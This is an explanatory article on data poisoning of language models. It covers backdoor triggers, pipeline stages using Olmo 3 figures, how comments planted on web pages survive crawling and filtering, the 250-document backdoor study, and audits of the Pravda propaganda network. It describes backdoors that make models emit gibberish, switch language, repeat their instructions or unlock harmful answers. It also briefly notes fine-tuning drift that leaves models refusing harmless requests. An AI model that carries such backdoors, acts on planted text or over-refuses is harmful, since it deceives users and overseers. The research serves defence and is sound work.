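# Data poisoning across the AI lifecycle, from pretraining to learning from users

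## What data poisoning is and where a model learns

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from, to change how the model behaves later. The attacker doesn't need to touch the finished model. The model derives its rules from examples, so anyone who can add examples to its training data has some influence over those rules. Researchers first studied the problem in spam filters and malware detectors. It now also affects large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, which learn from trillions of words written by strangers.

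Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for corrupted data, which the victim then trains on with their own procedure. Others also include attacks in which the attacker controls the training and hands over a corrupted model. The review uses "data poisoning" for corrupted data and "model poisoning" for tampering with the training procedure. The distinction matters in practice because someone who receives a dataset has different things to inspect than someone who receives a model.

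### Two aims

Some attackers want to make the model worse overall. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this an attack on availability. A spam filter that discards half of all legitimate mail, for example, is unusable. Other attackers want to cause one particular behaviour and leave everything else unchanged. They might want a virus scanner to always pass a certain malicious program, or a chatbot to give a slanted answer on one subject. The taxonomy calls this a violation of integrity.

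Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, write both aims as a single nested problem. In the inner problem, the developer trains a model on whatever data arrives, including the poison. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison based on the model that training will produce. An attacker who wants to do general damage looks for data that makes the trained model as wrong as possible on ordinary cases, while one who wants to plant a specific error picks the wrong answers in advance and looks for data that makes the model give them.

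Developers tend to notice general damage because accuracy falls, but a model with a planted behaviour can still have normal test scores. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes "safety alignment drift", in which further training leaves a model less willing to refuse harmful requests, or too quick to refuse harmless ones. This drift fits neither aim neatly, because the change is broad but affects only one part of the model's behaviour, and a test of general ability might miss it.

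### Backdoors, triggers and success rates

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present.

Suppose someone adds conversations to a recipe assistant's training data in which every cook who mentions owning a red kettle is told to add turnips. After training, the assistant recommends turnips to users who mention owning a red kettle and gives everyone else sensible recipes. The mention of the kettle is the trigger, and the turnip advice is the backdoor. A developer who tests the assistant on a thousand ordinary dinner questions will find nothing odd unless one of them mentions a red kettle.

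The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears. If a tester asks 200 questions that mention the kettle and 150 of the answers include turnips, the rate is 75%. The tester should also ask the same questions without the kettle, since some dishes do call for turnips. If 4 of those 200 answers include them, the background rate is 2%. Fendley and colleagues add a measure of "clean performance", which is how well the model still does on inputs without poison.

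An attack success rate means little without knowing how many attempts each case got. If a weaker backdoor produces turnips on one try in five, the success rate with one attempt per question is about 20%. If the same model gets ten independent attempts per question, and a question counts as a success when any of the ten answers contains turnips, the rate is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Early experiments on text used a fixed word as the trigger. Later ones used a topic, a sentence structure or the language of the question, so Li and colleagues prefer to think of triggers as conditional patterns. Not every specific attack needs a trigger. If an attacker made the assistant recommend turnips for all soups, the behaviour would be targeted but have no trigger. Fendley and colleagues count such attacks as poisoning too.

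### Early history

Biggio and Roli date the earliest poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010. These attacks targeted security tools, which have to learn from material that criminals send. In 2006 Perdisci and colleagues used fake network traffic to mislead a system that wrote signatures for computer worms. Nelson and colleagues then showed that spam containing words from legitimate mail could teach a filter to block legitimate mail. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked a popular classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. They trained it on 100 images to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. Adding a single image, calculated to do the most harm, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in their example runs. This result is a worst case because their attacker knew the algorithm and all the training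 data, an assumption they called generally unrealistic. In 2017 Gu and colleagues brought backdoors to image recognition by putting a small patch on some training pictures and changing their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to the attacker's chosen class.

Biggio and colleagues noted in their 2012 paper that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but may well be able to supply new data to it. The point still applies to language models, whose exposure to poisoning depends largely on who can supply training data and when.

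### The life of a language model

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. A saved version of the parameters is called a checkpoint. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their training is unusually easy to study because the institute published the data, code and checkpoints for every stage.

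Work on a model starts with data collection. The Olmo team gathered web pages, academic PDFs and other text, then removed duplicates, leaving a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into a pool like this. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) also describes "third-party content injection", in which people without a page of their own place text on other people's pages, where a crawler may pick it up.

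Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion tokens of more selective text and 50 or 100 billion from long documents, depending on the model's size. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these steps took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the final evaluation. Poison discovered afterwards is expensive to remove because the model may have to be trained again from scratch.

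A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, meaning all training between pretraining and release, turns it into a useful one. The first step is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of examples that show the wanted behaviour. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 2,152,112 examples in the published fine-tuning set for Olmo 3's Instruct models, which are meant for everyday chat. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), 302,406 of these examples, or about 14%, come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot.

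Preference training follows, using judgments of which answers are better. Some developers first train a reward model on those judgments, then use its scores to guide the main model's training. Others train the main model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as the Olmo team did with about 260,000 pairs. People do not have to write or rank the answers. In the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, the preferred answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. Whoever supplies those models therefore influences the data. The Olmo team finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones, often after an automatic check.

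Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures of 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training and 5.93 trillion for its pretraining. SmolLM3, another open model, had 37.5 billion and 8 trillion. The poison rate is the share of all training data at a given stage that is poisoned, so the same amount of planted text would produce a rate about 130 times higher in Olmo 3's post-training than in its pretraining. The rate can mislead, though, since Souly and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes.

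Access seems to follow the opposite pattern, with earlier stages easier for outsiders to reach. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that arbitrary people on the web can reach pretraining data, while attacks on later stages assume access to some part of the developer's pipeline. That is right as a rule of thumb, but the WildChat figure shows an exception. Members of the public typed one side of those conversations, which ended up in a fine-tuning set without their needing any access to the developer's pipeline.

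At release, the developer offers the model as a service or publishes a checkpoint. Other people download checkpoints, fine-tune them on their own data and share the results, sometimes as an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that attaches to the original model. Someone who uses a model after several such steps depends on everyone who worked on it earlier. Provenance, a record of where data or a model came from and what people did to it, would let that user check their work.

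A model may keep learning after release. When its interactions become data that changes it, they create a feedback loop. The poisoning risk was known by 2014, when *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* pointed out that attackers can target classifiers that retrain on data from their own use. The public saw an example in 2016, when Twitter users turned Microsoft's chatbot Tay abusive within hours.

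Persistent memory is text that an assistant stores and reads again in later sessions, such as a note that the user is vegetarian. Unlike the other ways a model learns, it doesn't change the parameters. The assistant behaves differently because it has different text to work from.

The amounts in this table are Olmo 3's, where a figure exists; the fine-tuning and preference figures are for its Instruct models.

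| Stage | Data that goes in | Who can write to it | How much | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Web pages, academic papers, other text | Anyone who publishes online or can add text to someone else's page | About 9 trillion tokens | Nothing yet; no model exists |
| Pretraining | A selection from the collected text | The same people, if their text survives filtering | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Parameters |
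| Fine-tuning | Requests with good answers | Dataset makers and contributors; chatbot users whose logs go in; suppliers of models that write examples | 2.15 million examples | Parameters |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Human raters, or suppliers of the models that write the answers | About 260,000 pairs | Parameters, including the reward model's if there is one |
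| Release | Published checkpoints and adapters; other people's fine-tuning data | Anyone who shares an altered copy or supplies data for one | Varies with each copy | Parameters of that copy |
| Retraining on user data | Conversations, ratings, corrections | Users | Depends on the developer | Parameters |
| Persistent memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The user, the assistant and, in some designs, authors of documents it reads | Depends on the product | Stored text only |

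### Prompt injection and where the line blurs

People often confuse poisoning with prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into the text that a finished model reads. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model opens while working for someone else. Both work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

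Their taxonomy separates the attacks by what the attacker controls. Data poisoning requires control over some training data, and indirect prompt injection requires control over something the model reads in use. Li and colleagues use a simpler test for fine-tuning attacks, counting only those that change the model's parameters and excluding those that change only the prompt or the retrieved text. This distinction matters because an injected instruction works only while it is in the model's context, so the next user, in a new conversation, gets the same model as before. Poison in the parameters remains across conversations and is carried into every copy of the model.

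Persistent memory is a borderline case. If an assistant reads an injected instruction and saves it as a note, the instruction returns in later sessions. No parameters have changed, so by the strict rule this is still prompt injection. To the user it looks far more like poisoning, although it normally affects only that user and deleting the note removes it. A feedback loop can turn prompt injection into poisoning. If a conversation containing an injection is logged and the developer trains on the logs, the injected text helps to set the model's parameters.

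The two attacks can also start with the same text. Text planted on a public web page is a prompt injection when an AI agent opens the page, and it becomes data poisoning if a crawler copies the page and the copy later ends up in a model's pretraining data. Developers filter out most of what crawlers copy before pretraining.

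## How planted web text reaches a pretraining corpus

The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion web documents and put about 3 billion of them into its pretraining mix. Planted text has to pass the same cleaning as other web text. Developers designed that cleaning to improve data quality, so when it stops an attacker, it is mostly by accident.

### From web page to training text

Before text planted on a web page, such as a comment under a recipe, can get into a model, a crawler has to copy the page. A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly releases each hold about 2 billion pages. Some sites block crawlers or ask them to stay away. Others are archived without their text, because Common Crawl saves a page's raw code without running the scripts that many sites use to load text. *Pravda in the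 pipeline* (2026), an audit of the archive by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, describes how this limitation largely kept out the propaganda network Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that repackage state media. Glassbridge's sites load their articles by script, and the archived copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text.

Extraction software then strips away the code, menus and other clutter to leave plain text. It may also remove comments, or it may keep them as part of the article. If it keeps the comment about turnips, the recipe and the comment become a single document, and nearly every later step accepts or rejects them together.

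Simple rules then filter the pages. Ettinger and colleagues list what each rule removed from Olmo 3's web data. A blocklist of spam and adult addresses removed only about 1% of the documents. Limits on length removed 40%, limits on symbols 22%, and a check for repetition within a document 13%. Other rules deleted stock phrases such as "read more", and a language filter discarded pages that didn't look English. About 15% of the original documents remained.

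Many of those were copies, often of the same page from different months. Removing exact duplicates cut the collection by two thirds, and removing near-duplicates cut what was left by almost a quarter. A final pass deleted long passages that recurred across documents. Deduplication weakens a campaign that republishes one article on hundreds of sites, since only one copy stays in, but it doesn't remove the soup page if no other page has the same recipe.

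The last big cut is for quality. The Olmo team trained a classifier with helpful answers and chatbot conversations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, then scored every document. They sorted the documents into 24 topics, discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of each, and repeated the highest-scoring documents up to seven times. The score reflects how a page reads, so a false claim in good prose can score well. If a page with a planted comment lands in the top tier, the model will see that comment several times.

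| Step for Olmo 3's web data | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Page code, menus, other clutter | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language filter | Spam and adult sites; pages that are too short, too long, full of symbols, repetitive or not in English | 38.7 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies with small differences | 9.8 billion |
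| Repeated passages | Recurring text inside documents | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | The lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and part of the rest | 3.15 billion |

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose or into questions and answers. More than half of the 100 billion tokens that Olmo 3 trained on after its main run came from sources the team labels synthetic, including flashcards made from Reddit text. A rewrite might drop the turnip comment, or it might turn the comment into a confident sentence in the recipe, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger.

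Other teams arrange the steps differently. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) reports that the MDR pipeline relies mainly on hand-written rules rather than learned classifiers, while the pipeline for the DCLM dataset ends with a learned quality filter. FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, adds its own rules. A page that one developer discards may therefore end up in another's training data.

### Weaknesses in how datasets were shared

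For years, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get material into a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two weaknesses in how people distributed datasets.

Storing billions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright problems, so many image datasets consisted of a list of links with captions. Anyone who wanted the dataset downloaded the pictures from the original sites, perhaps years after the list came out. By then some of the sites had changed hands, and a new owner could put a different picture at the old address. A study of ten such datasets found that between 0.3% and 6.5% of the images were on domains whose registration had lapsed. The researchers took over a few of these domains to see whether anyone still used the lists. They logged more than 800 downloads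 that they could have poisoned, and answered the requests with error messages.

The other weakness affected snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, especially Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot made before they do so preserves it for everyone who trains on that copy. Because Wikipedia made its snapshots on a predictable schedule, an attacker could time an edit to be included. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles were exposed, but noted that bans and limits on editing would lower the real figure. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one. The team based the estimate on the public record of past edits and did not edit any articles.

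For linked datasets, the researchers recommended cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if a file changes. Maintainers added hashes to six of the datasets, and the researchers wrote an option to check them for the most popular download tool. Checking hashes also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize and recompress pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

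For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot to give moderators time to revert vandalism. They estimated that allowing a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of vandalism reverted from 50% to 90%. They told Wikipedia about the problem and these remedies.

To see whether anyone had already exploited the first weakness, Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains whose owners and pictures had both changed. They found one suspicious case, which turned out to be a domain reseller showing adverts.

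Neither remedy works for Common Crawl. It has no trusted original to compare a page against, and ordinary web pages change constantly for innocent reasons. It also has no moderators who could correct a snapshot before release.

### Planting text in public comments

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026 by Victoria Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, takes up this harder case. Wikipedia supplied only 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents in Olmo 3's pool, or 0.067%. The researchers wanted to know whether an outsider could reach the rest of the web through comment sections, and whether anything planted there would survive the cleaning. They split the question into three probabilities:

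P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found signs of a comment system on 3.4%. To test whether planted comments would survive text extraction, they replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of such pages and ran the extraction software that the Olmo team uses. The software kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

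The third comes from Olmo 3's own filters. Of the pages with planted comments, 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. Multiplied together, these give about 5.5%. The full estimate is then:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The team simulated all of this and posted nothing on real websites, because posting there could have harmed the sites and their readers. They did check on their own test sites that a posted comment shows up in the page's code and in the extracted text.

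Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share, but the two figures have different bases. Wikipedia's is a share of the documents in the cleaned pool, while 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach that pool. On a common base, comments would be further ahead. Both figures are also ceilings. Reaching 0.13% would require someone to comment on every page with a comment section, with no moderator or spam filter removing anything, and nobody could corrupt every Wikipedia article. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comments, fewer than a quarter let people post without an account. Keeping only those pages would lower the comment estimate to roughly 0.03%.

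Even the lower figure is worrying, given the finding that about 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor. But the estimate is based on one crawl and one set of filters, so it may not apply to the large AI companies, whose crawlers and filters outsiders can't inspect.

Planting comments seemed to have little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted ones 5.5%, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Revising the planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters didn't significantly raise the pass rate either. Whether a planted comment gets through apparently depends on the page around it, which makes sense because the filters judge whole documents.

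Adverts were not a viable route into Common Crawl, although advertisers can pay to put their words on other people's pages. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that fill only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most adverts appeared inside separate frames whose contents the surrounding page can't access. The little text that did appear was stray code or came from the advertising platforms themselves.

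Graf's team also tested whether poison survives rewriting. For each of four kinds of planted text, they had a language model paraphrase between 257 and 310 filtered documents in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents, and a pattern meant to make a model repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. For poison meant to unlock harmful answers, the answers survived in 70% of cases but the trigger in only 6.7%, which would disable most of these backdoors. Plain claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore looks like a decent defence against strange-looking backdoors but a poor one against ordinary falsehoods.

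Some of the researchers' proposed remedies are fairly simple. Extraction software could separate comments from articles, so that developers can drop the comments or filter them more strictly. Developers could also compare successive copies of a page and flag new text from users. Website owners could help by requiring accounts and moderating comments, which many of them want to do anyway.

### Sabotage and self-defence

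Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, aims to make AI models worse rather than to control what they do. It asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted data. According to The Register's report, *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the organisers are industry insiders, and the reporter's source worked for a major US technology company involved in AI. The 250-document result, from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, inspired the campaign.

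According to Red Hot Cyber, an Italian security news site, the organisers have given up on regulation because they think the technology has already spread too far and AI companies' lobbying will keep governments from acting. They see sabotage as the only option left. Website owners who take part host the text willingly, so the campaign doesn't need to get anything past a moderator, but the crawler still has to follow the link and the text behind it still has to pass the filters. There appears to be no public measurement of how much of this text has reached a training set. The 250-document result doesn't prove that the campaign can work, because that experiment planted one narrow behaviour and left the models otherwise usable.

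Artists have a more limited aim. Glaze and Nightshade, free tools from the University of Chicago, change a picture in ways that people barely notice but that mislead an image generator during training. Glaze, released in 2023, makes it harder for a model to learn an artist's style. Nightshade, released in 2024, teaches the model wrong associations, so that it might draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. Its makers want to raise the cost of training on pictures without permission, so that developers have a reason to ask for a licence.

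Nightshade is data poisoning by the usual definition, even though artists alter only their own work and it doesn't affect developers who don't train on that work. Its protection may not last, because in 2025 other researchers presented LightShed, a program that detects and removes such changes. Both tools work on images, and neither gives novelists or bloggers a comparable way to protect text.

### The Pravda network

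The best-known suspected case of real-world poisoning is a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda, which the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages, and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have very few readers. The German broadcaster DW cites around 1,000 monthly visitors for some of them, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state channel RT. Analysts therefore suspect that the network publishes for machines to read, a practice they call "LLM grooming".

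Its articles might enter a model's pretraining data, or a chatbot might find them through a web search while answering a question. Most of the published evidence concerns web search, which doesn't poison pretraining data.

The alarm began with an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots, tested on 15 of the network's false claims, repeated them 33% of the time. Their summary describes the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data" and mentions search results as well as crawlers. Others then attributed the result to training data. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, for example, cites the same audit as evidence that the articles are in "the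 training data of major AI chatbots". An audit of chatbots that can search the web can't establish that, because a chatbot may have taken the false claim from a page it had just opened.

Planted text can reach chatbots quickly through web search. A journalist published a made-up article on his own website ranking himself the world's best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and within 24 hours leading chatbots were repeating it. The security writer Bruce Schneier retold this under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the chatbots must have found the article by searching, because no developer collects, cleans and trains on a page in a day.

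Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tried to distinguish deliberate manipulation from a shortage of good sources. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 8% of answers, but only four answers used one to support a falsehood. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. The researchers concluded that chatbots fall back on poor sources when there are no better ones, which is known as a data void.

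They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim while flagging it as disinformation. These objections seem fair, and they make the 33% figure hard to interpret. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time in May 2025. This later figure is also hard to interpret because it includes cases where the chatbot gave no answer.

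However, the conclusion that data voids explain the effect "rather than" manipulation goes a little too far. Manipulation would work best on subjects with little competing coverage, so successful manipulation would also produce citations on obscure topics. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. Their results do count against the idea that the network has broadly shifted chatbots' answers.

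How often the problem appears depends heavily on the questions. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked only at topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On contested claims, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated Kremlin-aligned material in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%, both using live search. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports a finding by the British think tank Demos that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported the claims of a different Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Demos calls placing such material for search-connected chatbots "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. The name adds to the confusion because no training takes place.

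*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarises a larger automated study that asked broader questions and found that leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier audits had suggested. They did so even less when the questions were about Ukraine in general. When the chatbots did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to small samples. GDI's result can also be right, because a typical user seldom asks about an event that only propaganda sites have covered.

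The most direct evidence for pretraining itself comes from DFRLab, which found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny part of an archive with billions of pages, and being in Common Crawl is only the first step toward entering a pretraining corpus. Olmo 3's web data ends in December 2024, before most of this growth, so it can include very few of these articles.

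DFRLab wanted to test whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had memorised Pravda articles, but the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of them were published. It tested older propaganda instead, giving the model the opening of an article to see whether it would continue with the original text. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had copied at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. A failed test doesn't prove that the text was absent from the training data, but the contrast suggests that filtering or chance matters more than the number of pages in the archive.

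Russian propaganda has reached at least one model's training data, and Pravda articles have reached an archive that many developers use. DFRLab predicts that the growing collection will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses". That may happen, especially in languages with less text online, but nobody has yet shown it for Pravda.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual European model, reports removing domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtering Russian-language pages by topic. The developers believe no one had done this for a language model before. Removing a known network is easy, but the same claims remain wherever other sites repeat them. For *SWARM* (2026), Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues asked trained coders to label 2,183 search results in nine languages. They found that a blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda,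 partly because many were on mainstream sites. Judging each page by its content worked better, and the best language model scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no missed pages and no false alarms. Smaller models often flagged pages that merely discussed a propaganda claim, so a developer who filtered training data with them would lose much of the reporting that debunks it.

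## How much poisoned pretraining data it takes and whether it survives later training

No filter removes every planted page, so some poisoned data will probably reach a pretraining corpus. Whether it matters depends on how much it takes to change a model's behaviour and whether post-training undoes the change.

### From a fixed share to a fixed count

Until recently, researchers who studied pretraining poisoning assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models look safer because developers train them on more text. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters would then train on 12 billion tokens, and an attacker would need to poison 12 million of them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attacker would need 260 million. Olmo 3 trained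 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so the attacker would need up to 5.9 billion, far more than most attackers could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest experiment of its kind at the time. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to vary the amount of clean data without changing the model. They ran every combination three times because training involves chance.

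The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger, was harmless. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, gibberish is easy to measure and shows up in a pretrained model straight away. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can only be measured after fine-tuning.

The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores very high. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the average rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

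The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That amount stays the same while the training data grows:

| Parameters | Training data | 0.1% of the data | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 12 million tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 40 million tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 140 million tokens | 0.0003% |
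| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 260 million tokens | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text per poisoned document as the smallest, but the backdoor still worked. It also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each model. The number needed is fairly described as "near-constant", though results weren't identical across model sizes. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model learned the behaviour last and most weakly.

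Souly and colleagues note that more clean data might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Dilution seems to be weak even when model size is fixed, since halving or doubling the clean data made little difference. This may be because the clean data doesn't contradict the poison. If 250 documents teach the recipe assistant from earlier to link red kettles to turnips, another billion recipes that never mention a red kettle won't teach it to unlearn the link.

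The team checked the result with a second behaviour, in which a model switches from English to German after the trigger. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, but models needed more examples when these were packed into a few training steps. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

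Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the amount of clean data hardly mattered. For Llama, they fitted a curve in which the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows with log(log *n*), where *n* is the dataset size. By this curve, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number needed by only three or four. They warn that other curves would fit about as well, so the result supports very slow growth but not this exact formula. The number needed also varies from case to case. *SilentCall* (2026), which covers agents that call software tools, again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset, but the number needed was considerably higher.

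Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours and say they don't know whether complex ones need more data. They also didn't put their models through realistic post-training. In a small trial, they trained the language-switching models to answer in English even when the question was in German. This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This trial favoured the defender, though, because the new examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to counter.

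Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in models with more than 13 billion parameters. It also argues that the number of documents needed was never an attacker's main obstacle, because getting any chosen text into a training set is harder. That seems right for a closed developer with unknown filters, but the estimates for public comments suggest that getting text into a corpus built from Common Crawl is easier.

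### When the share still matters

The finding about counts applies to backdoors. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied with both experiments and mathematics. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data contained poison, then compared the models' perplexity on clean text. Here a higher perplexity means that the model predicts ordinary text less well. With ε as the poison rate, they found that the damage Δ roughly follows a power law:

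Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ

The exponent *a* measures how fast the damage shrinks as the amount of poison falls. There is a simple argument that it should be 2. Training moves a model towards the point where its error is lowest. A little poison shifts that point by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the error rises with the square of the distance, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the training problem is smooth and the clean model is at the minimum. But the exponents they measured in language models were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length.

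To find out what could produce such exponents, they solved a much simpler problem exactly. The problem is a form of linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, and the data contains rare examples with extreme values. The learner caps the influence of any single example. A high cap lets it learn more from the rare clean examples, but also gives poisoned examples more weight. The best cap depends on the amount of poison, and this dependence produces a fractional exponent.

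The exponent also depends on how much data there is for each parameter. Let *q* describe the extreme values, with a smaller *q* meaning that they are more common. Then:

- when data is limited relative to the number of parameters, *a* = *q* / (*q* + 2);
- when data is ample, *a* = 2 − 2/*q*.

For *q* = 2 these come to 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth with limited data and to a hundredth with ample data. In the smooth case it would fall to a ten-thousandth. With limited data, only a few clean examples bear on each parameter, so a single poisoned one can overwhelm them. The poison rate then determines how many parameters are hit. With ample data every parameter gets some poison, but also plenty of clean examples to outweigh it. (If extreme values are very common, with *q* below about 1.24, the order reverses and ample data gives the smaller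 exponent.)

The link to real language models is more tentative. Halder and colleagues suggest that the length of training acts like the cap, because a model learns strong patterns early and weak ones late. That step relies on assumptions they haven't proved, and they checked the main one on a single model with 168 million parameters. Their experiments also used higher poison rates than most work on backdoors.

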